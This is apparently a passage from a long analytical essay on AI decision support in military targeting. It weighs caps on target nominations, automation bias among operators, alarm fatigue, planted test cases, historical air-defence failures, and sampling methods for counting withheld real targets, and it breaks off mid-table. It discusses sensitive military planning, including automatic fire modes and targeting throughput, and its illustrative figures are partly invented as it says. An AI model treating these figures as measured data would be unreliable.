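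A second AI system could also re-examine the target itself, but this helps less if both systems make the same mistakes. Suppose a detector produces 1,000 nominations, 900 of them right, and in testing the second system stops 80 per cent of false nominations and 5 per cent of right ones. In one case, the two systems' mistakes are unrelated. In the other, 60 of the 100 false nominations come from a fault both systems share, such as training on the same misleading pictures, and the second system stops none of those 60.

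| | No second check | Unrelated mistakes | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right nominations left | 900 | 855 | 855 |
| False nominations left | 100 | 20 | 68 |
| Precision | 90% | 97.7% | 92.6% |

With a shared fault, more than three times as many false nominations get through, while an operator who trusts the test result will expect only 20. The operator may also mistake the agreement of two systems for independent confirmation. With or without the fault, the second check wrongly stops 45 valid nominations, so this method withholds real targets too. It barely shortens the queue, which still holds 875 cases without the shared fault and 923 with it.

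The ICRC warns that when several decision support systems feed into one process, an error in one can cascade through the rest. It gives no rate for this, and the 60 shared errors used here are invented. An army could measure the overlap by giving both systems the same known false cases and counting how many both wrongly accept. A second check is more likely to catch the first system's errors if it uses a different sensor and doesn't receive the first system's result. The search for nearby civilians is separate in this way, because a detector that mistakes a lorry for a launcher doesn't affect a list of hospitals.

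### Automatic defence against mass attack

No army can add reviewers fast enough to deal with a *saturation attack*, in which the enemy fires more missiles than the defenders can handle at once. If 30 missiles are 90 seconds from a base and the crew needs 15 seconds to decide what to do about each, the crew can decide on only six.

In an automatic mode, people decide beforehand which area to defend, which speeds and flight paths count as an attack, and how long the mode stays on. The software then fires at whatever meets those conditions. The number of outputs no longer matters to the crew because nobody judges each missile, but that also means the system has stopped being decision support.

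In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (2020), Jones, Kress and colleagues, then students at the US Naval Postgraduate School, simulated this change. They divided the time before a missile's arrival among the steps needed to stop it. People made the decisions in the low-stress scenario, AI assisted them in the two moderate ones, and the system was fully automated in the high-stress one. The study supports automation when time is short, but it left simulating several engagements at once, such as 30 missiles arriving together, for future work.

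Automatic fire is easiest to justify against incoming missiles because few other objects move like them. Friendly aircraft are the main exception, such as the British Tornado that a Patriot shot down in 2003. A lorry parked in a town has no speed or flight path that marks it as a threat, so firing automatically on preset conditions would be far more dangerous there. The ICRC (2026) sees militaries loosening the limits on where they use autonomous weapons and against what. An automatic mode that is safe enough for defending a warship could spread to places where it is too dangerous to use.

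### What the Air Force experiments found

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force said that in the first experiment, AI made planning seven times as fast and made no more mistakes than people did.

DASH 2 tested how well software could choose a weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Six company teams and one military team watched crews do this by hand, then had two weeks to build tools to help the crews. The Air Force then compared the speed, quantity and quality of the crews' work with and without the software.

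Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that ran the experiment, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that this is 400 times as many options per minute. If a person spent one minute checking each of the software's options, and the human options needed no further check, the software would be only about five times as fast.

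The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), adds that two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is around 300 per problem, but nobody has to check them all, because they are alternatives and a commander needs only one good solution to each problem. Each target nomination, however, can lead to a separate attack, so high output in DASH 2 is poor evidence that a targeting team could cope with thousands of nominations.

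The accounts also differ on quality. The Department of War reports that the software was as accurate as people, and that in one case changing an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90. Claude was more cautious and said that not all of the options would work. He gave the example of software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which would look sensible to a reviewer who didn't know the weapon and the weather.

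If 70 per cent of options are valid and their errors are unrelated, a commander who sees three has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one valid option. But if the software does not account for cloud cover, all three may fail for the same reason. Claude blamed the two-week deadline for the missing safeguards and expected later versions to do better, though he thought a person would still have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

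DASH 3, which included Canadian and British operators, produced better results on a broader task, planning whole sequences of action. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute and that 97 per cent of the best system's plans were workable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans were workable. If people did as badly in DASH 2, software could have matched them and still made many mistakes.

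The 97 per cent figure is for the best system and comes from the Air Force's own account, which does not give the number of plans tested. The simulation left out most weather, and operators added effects such as closed airfields by hand, so DASH 3 may not have tested the kind of error that Claude described. Researchers measured the operators' workload in DASH 2, but the official account omits the figures, which would best show whether people could keep up.

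### Forbidding some uses altogether

Some critics think software should not choose targets at all, and faster checking doesn't address their objection. Article 36, a British advocacy group, wants states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) object that such systems turn people into objects to be processed and use their personal data to label them for violence. They want people to have the right to keep their data out of these systems.

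Guyot and Moyes do not discuss caps, but a cap would address few of their objections. Software may have to sort a whole city's data to nominate 200 people a day. Lowering the limit to 20 would spare some people from attack, but the software would still process everyone's data.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) raises the separate problem that the law of war calls for qualitative judgements, while a machine offers a statistical inference in their place. Supporters of caps could reply that ten minutes per case gives an officer time to look at other evidence. But if the officer has no other evidence, and the nomination rests on a pattern in phone records that nobody can explain, more time to study the score won't help much.

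The argument about personal data is strongest for nominations of people and barely applies to a rocket launcher under trees. Guyot and Moyes would still halt both, because they also want humans to remain responsible for decisions to kill. They reject the claim that AI targeting will protect civilians and argue that in practice it has brought more attacks with little human evaluation, though their statement gives no figures for this. A complete halt would also end detections of launchers about to fire, the loss Lowrance and colleagues most want to avoid.

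The ICRC would allow fewer uses of AI decision support. It accepts that these systems can help avoid civilian harm, for instance by alerting armed forces to civilians nearby, but it asks those forces to decide whether to use a system at all before deciding how. It would keep these systems out of nuclear command and control entirely. It would also forbid them to generate target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons that attack people without further human action. It says armed forces should use a system only for tasks and settings in which they have specifically tested and reviewed it.

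The ICRC also wants limits on what types of target autonomous weapons can attack, and on where and for how long they can be used. In August 2026 its president and the head of the UN renewed their call for rules on such weapons. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the two categories of most concern are weapons whose effects operators cannot adequately predict and weapons that target people directly.

### How restrictions cut volume, and where they fall short

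Armies could apply the same kinds of restriction to decision support. Suppose a system produces 1,000 nominations a day: 350 people, 250 buildings and 400 pieces of military equipment, 100 of them in towns. The rules below apply one after another.

| Restriction | Illustrative rule | Nominations left per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,000 |
| Task | No nominating people from data about them | 650 |
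| Target type | Only military equipment, such as launchers and radars | 400 |
| Place | Only outside towns | 300 |
| Period | Permission ends after 30 days unless the system passes a new test | 300, then none without a new test |

These rules remove 70 per cent of the nominations without capping their number. They can take effect before the model runs, so no queue of 700 withheld targets builds up for commanders to see. The army also learns less about what it is missing. Analysts can still search for those targets by other means, though this involves delays and mistakes.

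The time limit reflects the ICRC's point that training data can lose their value quickly once a war begins, because each side changes its tactics to surprise the other. A system that passed its tests in peacetime may need retesting within weeks. The ICRC also wants armed forces to be able to suspend a system when reviews find problems, and to retest it before using it again.

Restrictions work only if people can't evade them through the wording. If a rule forbids software from nominating people, the software could still nominate the cars they drive or the houses where they sleep. Restricting it to military equipment closes that gap, but someone still has to decide whether a pickup truck with a gun mount counts. Guyot and Moyes avoid some of these arguments by covering any system that generates, identifies or recommends targets. Their definition would probably also cover a chatbot that ranks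 a list written by people.

Permitted uses can still produce more work than operators can do. The team of six that could check 200 cases a day at ten minutes each would fall behind with 300. Restrictions might help by leaving simpler cases. If a launcher in open country takes six minutes to check, the same team could manage 336 a day. But in a major offensive, the 300 nominations might become 1,500, all of them permitted, and the team would have about 80 seconds for each. Restrictions by use don't tighten as the load grows, so an army that enforced all of them would still have to decide how many of the remaining nominations to show operators.

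## Whether operators check less carefully as outputs multiply

Supporters of caps expect operators who have 80 seconds for each nomination to check less carefully than they would with ten minutes. If that is wrong, a cap withholds real targets without improving the remaining checks. The dispute is hard to settle because four problems can cause poor checking, and people often call all of them "fatigue" or "overload".

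| Problem | What operators tend to do | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Too many outputs | Leave some unopened | A cap, or more staff |
| Too little time for each | Open them all but look briefly | A fixed checking time, pacing |
| Too many false alarms | Ignore or delay even the true ones | A stricter threshold, a better model |
| Too much trust in a system that is usually right | Approve without looking for contrary evidence | Tests of attention, independent evidence |

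A targeting cell can have several of these problems at once, and solving one can make another worse. For example, a stricter threshold removes false alarms, but the resulting list is nearly always right, which gives operators more reason to trust it.

The experiments on supervising missiles and drones showed that people perform worse when they control too many at once, and the experiments with faulty alerts showed that false alarms slow people down. Neither set of experiments measured how carefully people check a long list of target nominations.

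### Hospital alarms

Hospitals have measured how people respond after many false alarms. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They called an alarm nonactionable if it was wrong or the patient needed no treatment or consultation. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87 per cent were nonactionable in intensive care and 99 per cent on an ordinary ward.

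The team then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window, and counted the nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
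|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

In intensive care, the typical response time was ten times as long after 80 nonactionable alarms as after fewer than 30, although the group with the most prior nonactionable alarms contained only 27 alarms. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower.

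The study was too small to adjust for how busy each nurse was or how ill the patient was. A patient who sets off 80 alarms may also create more work. And because nearly every alarm was nonactionable, counting the nonactionable ones was almost the same as counting all of them. The results can't show whether nurses slowed down because so many alarms were nonactionable or because there were so many in total.

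A later study from the same hospital helps separate the causes. It covered 38 nurses and 100 children, and only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* gives the response times. Nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes, and those with more took 10.6. Nurses took 5.5 minutes if there had been no earlier alarm and 10.7 if there had. Response times rose 15 per cent with every hour of the shift. If that increase compounds, a nurse takes about three times as long after eight hours.

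Workload, earlier alarms and tiredness therefore all seem to matter. But the nurses were still paying attention. They answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 for other alarms. Leaving the less dangerous kinds until later is sensible when only one alarm in 235 needs action.

Operators can respond quickly to an alert without responding well. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* describes intensive care nurses who silenced alarms, ignored them or switched them off without finding the cause. Nurses dealt effectively with 39 per cent of alarms before the hospital introduced a manual and 47 per cent afterwards. Other changes could explain the improvement, and nurses still did not deal effectively with most alarms.

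### Cyber alerts that nobody opens

Figures from cyber defence look more dramatic. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, which sells security software. Security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67 per cent of them, and said that 83 per cent were false. According to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a typical large organisation receives over 17,000 alerts a week, or about 2,400 a day, and more than half are false.

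However, thousands of alerts a day may not be typical. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) notes that no standard benchmark exists, and cites a median of roughly 100 alerts a day, with the largest organisations approaching 1,000. The figures probably differ partly because the sources count alerts differently and cover different organisations.

In the Vectra AI survey, false alarms account for most of the overload. If teams could deal with 33 per cent of 4,484 alerts, they had time for about 1,480. Only 17 per cent of the 4,484, or about 760, were real, so a perfect filter would have left teams with about twice as much time as they needed. A targeting team facing a large army, however, could receive thousands of nominations that are all correct, and better filtering would not shorten that list.

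Leaving an alert unopened is also different from checking it carelessly. Ndichu and colleagues measure the two separately, using an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, and a false positive rate, the share of harmless events that analysts wrongly call malicious. The 67 per cent in the survey refers to alerts that teams did not handle, so it is weak evidence of how well they checked the rest. A targeting cell that left two thirds of its nominations unopened would miss targets, but the unopened nominations would not lead it to attack the wrong people. The risk of wrongful attack rises if a commander insists on clearing the list and operators approve what they would otherwise have skipped.

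Conklin and colleagues describe a submarine technician who helps manage weapons and also watches a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly 1,000 devices. Some alerts concern faults the crew can't fix at sea. The technician may learn to ignore the display, or may start approving whatever the AI recommends.

They propose estimating how busy the technician is from data the submarine already records. More than 15 tracked vessels, three manoeuvres in an hour or a powered-up weapon would each indicate a high load. The software would then handle more of the low-value alerts itself. It would show the technician more alerts when the submarine's outside connections were active and a cyberattack was more likely.

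This would adjust the flow to the conditions on board, which a fixed daily cap can't do. But Conklin and colleagues ran no experiment. Their central claim is that such data can predict when people review less well, and they call it a hypothesis. They also warn that their design could teach operators to approve without thinking. To counter this, they would record everything the software handled alone and regularly require a person to review a sample.

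### Trusting a system that is usually right

Automation bias can occur with a single output and plenty of time, so a cap on outputs may not reduce it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for this bias in 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

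People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They did so slightly more often in the harder rounds, but this is weak evidence that time pressure increases reliance on AI. The harder rounds always came last, and they also hid more of the aircraft. Someone who can't see the tail has good reason to take advice, whatever the time limit.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer when given AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI and 16 per cent for those who knew most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make some operators more willing to follow its advice.

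For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets did much better than the public. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

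The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, about as good as guessing. The difference in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. But the groups took the survey three years apart, and the study can't show that military training caused the difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and they treat this as a sign of distrust. There may be another explanation, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 520 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, which is close to that total.

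Real operators may follow wrong advice more often than these cadets did. The advice in the experiment was wrong half the time, which gives people a reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Pressure can also lead people to reject correct information from a machine. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes did so in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified.

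None of these participants had to work through a long list. The cadets judged ten aircraft in a survey that typically took 12 minutes, so the experiment can't show what they would have done with 1,000.

### What "accept, accept, accept" can show

Katrina Manson describes an artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" while using a real military system. According to GZERO Media's summary, she also says the process moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check.

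This account shows that a trained soldier who distrusted the system at first can still end up approving its outputs almost automatically, so there is good reason to doubt assurances that professional scepticism will prevent this. But it doesn't establish whether he was short of time, too trusting or unable to check. It also gives no error rate. If 98 of every 100 outputs were right, someone who accepted them all would be right 98 per cent of the time but would still approve two mistakes.

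One operator's account cannot show that he would have checked more carefully with fewer targets. Computer records, if the system keeps them, could provide better evidence. An auditor could compare quiet and busy days, looking at how long each target stayed on the screen before the operator accepted it and how many of the targets he rejected.

### When mistakes are rare, people miss more of them

The strongest evidence against shorter, cleaner lists comes from research on visual search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for targets in a simulated baggage check. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in 100 did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

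Reviewers check nominations for rare mistakes, such as a farm vehicle that the software has labelled as a launcher. If nearly every nomination is correct, they may stop expecting mistakes and miss the few that appear.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change consistently. The shift was not significantly smaller among professionals than among novices, so experience alone may not protect a military reviewer from it. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, which suggests that the published average is too high.

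Attention may also drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10 or 50 per cent of the searches, and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

A list with fewer false nominations can still be safer overall. Suppose Wolfe's figures applied to reviewing nominations. Out of 1,000 nominations, 500 of them false, reviewers would approve 7 per cent of the false ones, or 35. If only 10 of the 1,000 were false, they would approve 30 per cent of those, or 3. Reviewers would be about four times as likely to approve each false nomination, but they would see only one-fiftieth as many.

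The effect is also a better argument against relying on strict thresholds than against caps. Cutting a list from 1,000 nominations to 200 lowers the share that are false only if the system keeps the nominations most likely to be correct, which most sensible caps would do.

Reviewers of nominations seldom find out quickly whether they were right, so they may be less prone to the effect than people in a laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was larger when people learned after each search whether their answer was correct. They also describe experiments on matching faces and spotting road hazards in which the effect appeared only with such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and applied the rare label more often. But operators can also learn from a system's reputation that mistakes are rare, even without feedback on their own decisions.

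### Planted cases and other ways to keep people checking

Airports already test their baggage screeners with fake threats. Software adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must retrain.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied whether planting test targets also helps people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in 10 per cent of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 planted targets, with feedback, to 150 ordinary trials raised the share of real targets that students found from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, with no significant rise in false alarms.

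The benefit was limited to the kind of target that was planted. In an experiment with 160 students, those who saw only one of the two letters in the planted trials got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that planted targets changed which shapes people looked at first but not how many they looked at, which may explain the result. If an army planted only farm vehicles labelled as launchers, its reviewers might get better at noticing those but not at noticing a family inside a building.

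Planted cases also take up time. They made up a quarter of all trials in Becker and colleagues' experiment, and the same share would use 50 of the 200 checks that a team of six can do in a day. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection beyond what two readers achieved. Becker and colleagues cite mixed results for a second searcher, who reduced the low-prevalence effect in one study but not in another.

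Planted cases can be used to measure operators' attention even if they don't improve it. Five a day would make up 2.5 per cent of the team's checks and give a commander 100 results in 20 days. If operators caught 80 of the 100, their true detection rate would probably lie between about 72 and 88 per cent. The software would have to remove each planted case as soon as the operator decided on it, because any that remained could lead to a fire order being sent for a real location. Training exercises avoid that risk, but people may check more carefully when they know they are in one.

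Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to search tasks, including making people answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Since slower answers didn't help, minimum viewing times may not either.

Researchers have also reduced the low-prevalence effect by telling people they had missed targets when they hadn't. A military that did this would be deceiving its own reviewers, who might then reject valid nominations.

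Operators who record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer have something to compare it with. Everyone in both aircraft experiments did this, so the cadets' 8.3 per cent already includes any benefit. The size of that benefit is unknown because no group saw the AI's answer first. The approach also takes longer, because the operator has to study each case from the beginning. Conklin and colleagues cite a long-running study at a working security centre that recommends a related change, showing analysts the evidence instead of a recommendation.

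Requiring operators to give reasons for an approval is another way to make them engage with the evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people question an output and verify it independently. Explanations supplied by the AI can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding. Kahn and colleagues do not say how large these effects are, and no published experiment appears to have measured how many false nominations a written reason would stop. An operator in a hurry could paste the same sentence into every case. Requiring a specific piece of evidence from another source would make this harder.

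### How far the results apply to targeting

The hospital results apply better to warnings, which also need a quick response, than to nominations, where a slow response may mean the operator is checking properly. Hospital alarms are also unusually unreliable. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* reports that between 85 and 99 per cent of alarms in intensive care are false or clinically insignificant. That is similar to the loose threshold in the launcher illustration, at which 85 per cent of outputs were false, but unlike a list of mostly correct nominations.

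Cyber defence resembles targeting more closely, because analysts have to weigh evidence. Research there provides good evidence that analysts leave alerts unopened, but much less evidence about how carefully they check the ones they open. The visual search experiments measure missed mistakes, but they mostly use simple images and ask participants to find something they can recognise, whereas someone reviewing target nominations may not know what a mistake will look like.

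An experiment could settle much of the dispute by giving operators the same cases at different arrival rates. For example, 60 trained targeting staff would each review 120 scored cases, meaning cases where the experimenters know the right answer, and 6 of these would be false. At six cases an hour, or ten minutes each, the review would take 20 hours, spread over several shifts. The same staff would work another 20 hours at 50 cases an hour, or 72 seconds each, which is the pace of the Army's goal for a 20-person cell. Another 120 scored cases would be mixed into the 1,000 they receive, with the same share of false cases throughout. Half the staff would do the fast shifts first, so that practice couldn't explain the result. Each set of scored cases would be reviewed slowly by one half and quickly by the other, so that an easier set couldn't explain it either.

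Each arrival rate would then have 360 planted errors. That is enough to tell whether operators approve 10 or 20 per cent of them, even though operators vary in skill. With only ten operators, each rate would have 60 errors, and a difference of that size could easily be chance.

Two more conditions would separate the causes. In one, operators would see 1,000 cases waiting but have ten minutes for each. If they did as badly as at the fast pace, seeing the queue would be the problem, and hiding it might work as well as a cap. In the other, 30 per cent of the cases would be false instead of 5 per cent, at both speeds, to show whether rare mistakes are harder to catch and whether hurrying makes that worse.

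If operators approved more false nominations only when they had less time, that result would provide the missing evidence for a cap based on checking time. If they approved just as many with ten minutes as with 72 seconds, supporters of higher volume would be right that a cap gives up targets without reducing errors. The experimenters would have to withhold feedback until the end of the experiment, since feedback can change how people respond to rare mistakes. They would also have to count the valid nominations that operators rejected, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

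## What withheld outputs cost, and how missed detections can be counted

Planted cases can show how operators treat the outputs they receive, but not how many real launchers never reached the screen. To judge whether a limit is worthwhile, a commander also needs to know how many real objects it hides and how much harm each omission does.

The harm from withholding an output depends largely on whether anyone can make up for the omission later. Nominating an ammunition depot as a target can usually wait a day, but if a launcher fires every six hours, the same delay allows four more salvos. A warning is useless once the missile has landed, and an alert about a school beside a target helps only while someone can still call off the strike.

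Delay can even improve a nomination. Stewart and Hinds, two advisers at the ICRC, discuss the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. The head of US Central Command said afterwards that his forces had lacked time to study the *pattern of life*, meaning who comes and goes around a place and when. Software can't speed this up, because observers have to wait for people to go about their days. But delay helps only if someone is watching the target, which is unlikely while the nomination sits unseen in a queue.

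Three official inquiries into air defence failures compared what the equipment showed with what the crew did. All three cases predate current AI decision support.

### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had known about the aircraft for about an hour, and another American ship had repeatedly reported that it was flying like an aircraft about to attack a ship. The Navy's investigation report, which the U.S. Navy (2018) has released with its opinions blacked out, reconstructs the last minutes:

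| Time | Iraqi aircraft | Crew of the Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 21:03 | 43 nautical miles away | An operator asks to radio a warning, and the officer in charge answers "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | Turns towards the ship at 32.5 miles | Nobody notices the turn |
| 21:07 | Fires the first missile | The officer sees the turn, sends for the captain and orders a warning |
| 21:08 | Fires the second missile | The crew radio two warnings and start arming the decoy launchers |
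| 21:09 | Both missiles hit | Nobody has fired a weapon |

The radar was tracking the aircraft when it turned, but no alert drew anyone's attention to the change. The ship had an audible alarm for incoming missiles, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the sailor at that console had switched it off because, he later explained, it sounded too easily and distracted him from other work. Nobody knows whether it would have sounded that night. The equipment may have had faulty or outdated data on the missile, and neither of its two operators saw a warning on the screen. The case shows that an operator may silence an alarm that sounds too often, but not that this alarm would have saved the ship.

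Much of the fault lay elsewhere. The weapons control post was empty, a technician had gone to the toilet, and the gun designed to shoot down missiles was on standby. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. But the House Armed Services Committee found that the crew could only have made a hit less likely, not ruled one out, Time reported.

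The crew also had reasons to expect no attack. Iraq was almost an ally, and its aircraft had flown about 330 such missions in nine months without attacking an American warship. An alert on every flight would have produced about 330 false alarms before the real attack. Three days earlier, however, when a similar aircraft approached the destroyer Coontz, its crew radioed the aircraft at 39 miles, turned the ship broadside, and readied a missile and decoys. They did this without waiting for clearer evidence of an attack, though their defences went untested because the pilot never turned towards them.

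### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with some 290 people on board. The cruiser's crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. Data tapes from the ship's Aegis system show that the airliner was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

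The mistake began with a single reading of a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport Flight 655 had just left. The operator had pointed his identification equipment there, and it did not follow the airliner automatically. He reported an F-14. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the report.

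Shortly before the ship fired, another crew member called out that the aircraft was losing altitude, although his console should have shown it climbing. The senior air defence officer passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. The captain had less than a minute to decide. Medical specialists who advised the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an attack reject information that contradicts this expectation.

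The system had the right altitude, but the large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not show it in real time. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking into a way for those screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He also wanted captains to have a way to separate crucial information from the rest. The case therefore supports giving more prominence to evidence against an attack. Crowe doubted that the altitude would have settled the decision, but General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal.

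The inquiry does not establish that the crew received too many alerts. They were fighting small boats at the time, and one of the ship's guns was out of action. The airliner had taken off from an airport that Iranian fighters also used, and it did not answer radio warnings. An inexperienced officer held an important air defence post. A cap on outputs would not have stopped the false report of a descent, because that report came from a person.

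### Patriot, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly fighters, one American and one British, and killed three crew members, as Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified friendly aircraft as attacking missiles.

The batteries also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or casualties. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the two mistakes amount to about one in 20,000 flights. But if the batteries fired at nothing else, two of their 11 targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly. Even a very low error rate can kill friendly crews when there are thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

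The Board blamed poor equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, weak data links with other air defence systems, and a largely automatic procedure whose operators had learned to trust the software. That procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but there were only nine missiles among thousands of friendly flights. Stewart and Hinds cite the shootdowns as an example of automation bias.

The Board did not list too many alerts among the main causes, and a cap would not have corrected a wrong classification. But the case shows a danger in giving warnings their own uncapped channel. If a warning leads almost automatically to firing, a false warning can kill people on the operator's own side, as a withheld one can.

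### Why records leave out missed detections

These three failures came to light because people died. When a threshold filters out a real launcher, the mistake may leave no evidence, because nobody sees the output to check it.

Accuracy figures based on operators' decisions therefore cover only displayed outputs. In the example of 10,000 objects, the strict setting shows 114 outputs, and if operators check them correctly they will confirm 64 launchers, a precision of 56 per cent. They cannot calculate coverage, because their records omit the other 36 launchers. Statisticians call this distortion *verification bias*.

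When these figures are missing, a harmful change can look like an improvement. Suppose the commander raises the threshold until the system shows only 58 outputs, 46 of them launchers. Recorded precision rises to 79 per cent, but the number of hidden launchers also rises, from 36 to 54. An officer who saw only the precision figure would probably approve the change.

To count missed detections, the software should first save the image and score of each object it withholds, along with the reason the object never reached an operator. If a launcher was withheld because of a cap, the fix is more reviewers or a better ranking, but if a bad merge was the cause, the software needs to be repaired.

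### Checking a random sample

Someone can then regularly check a random sample of the withheld objects. The strict setting withholds 9,886 objects, including the 36 launchers, or about one launcher in every 275. A sample of 300 will contain about one launcher on average, and about a third of such samples will contain none.

Finding none does not prove that there are none. If a share r of the withheld objects are real, then

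chance of finding none in 300 checks = (1 − r)³⁰⁰

If r is 1 per cent, the chance of finding no launchers in 300 checks is about 5 per cent. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. For any large sample that finds none, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives this upper bound on the rate. But 1 per cent of 9,886 is still 99 launchers. With 64 launchers on the screen and up to 99 hidden, coverage could be as low as 39 per cent. A commander who heard only that 300 checks had found nothing might think the limit harmless when it could be hiding more launchers than it shows.

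Finding one launcher leaves just as much doubt. The 95 per cent range then runs from 1 hidden launcher to about 180.

At ten minutes each, 300 checks take 50 hours, or about a day and a half for the team of six. If the team sets aside 30 of its 200 daily checks, the sample takes ten days. Reviewers could probably dismiss an obvious shed much faster, but they may miss the few launchers because they expect none. If they overlooked 30 per cent, as people did in the simulated baggage search when targets were rare, they would count about 25 hidden launchers when there were 36. Mixing the sample into the ordinary queue without a label would make reviewers less likely to assume every object in it is false. The team could also add known launchers to measure how many reviewers overlook.

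### Sampling more heavily just below the threshold

A simple random sample spends most of its checks on objects that look nothing like a launcher. Objects that almost reached the threshold are much more likely to be real. In the example, 471 withheld objects score between the loose and strict settings, and 26 of them are launchers. The other 9,415 score lower and include only 10. The same 300 checks can be divided between the two bands:

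| Score | Withheld objects | Launchers among them | Objects checked | Launchers found, on average | Each one found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
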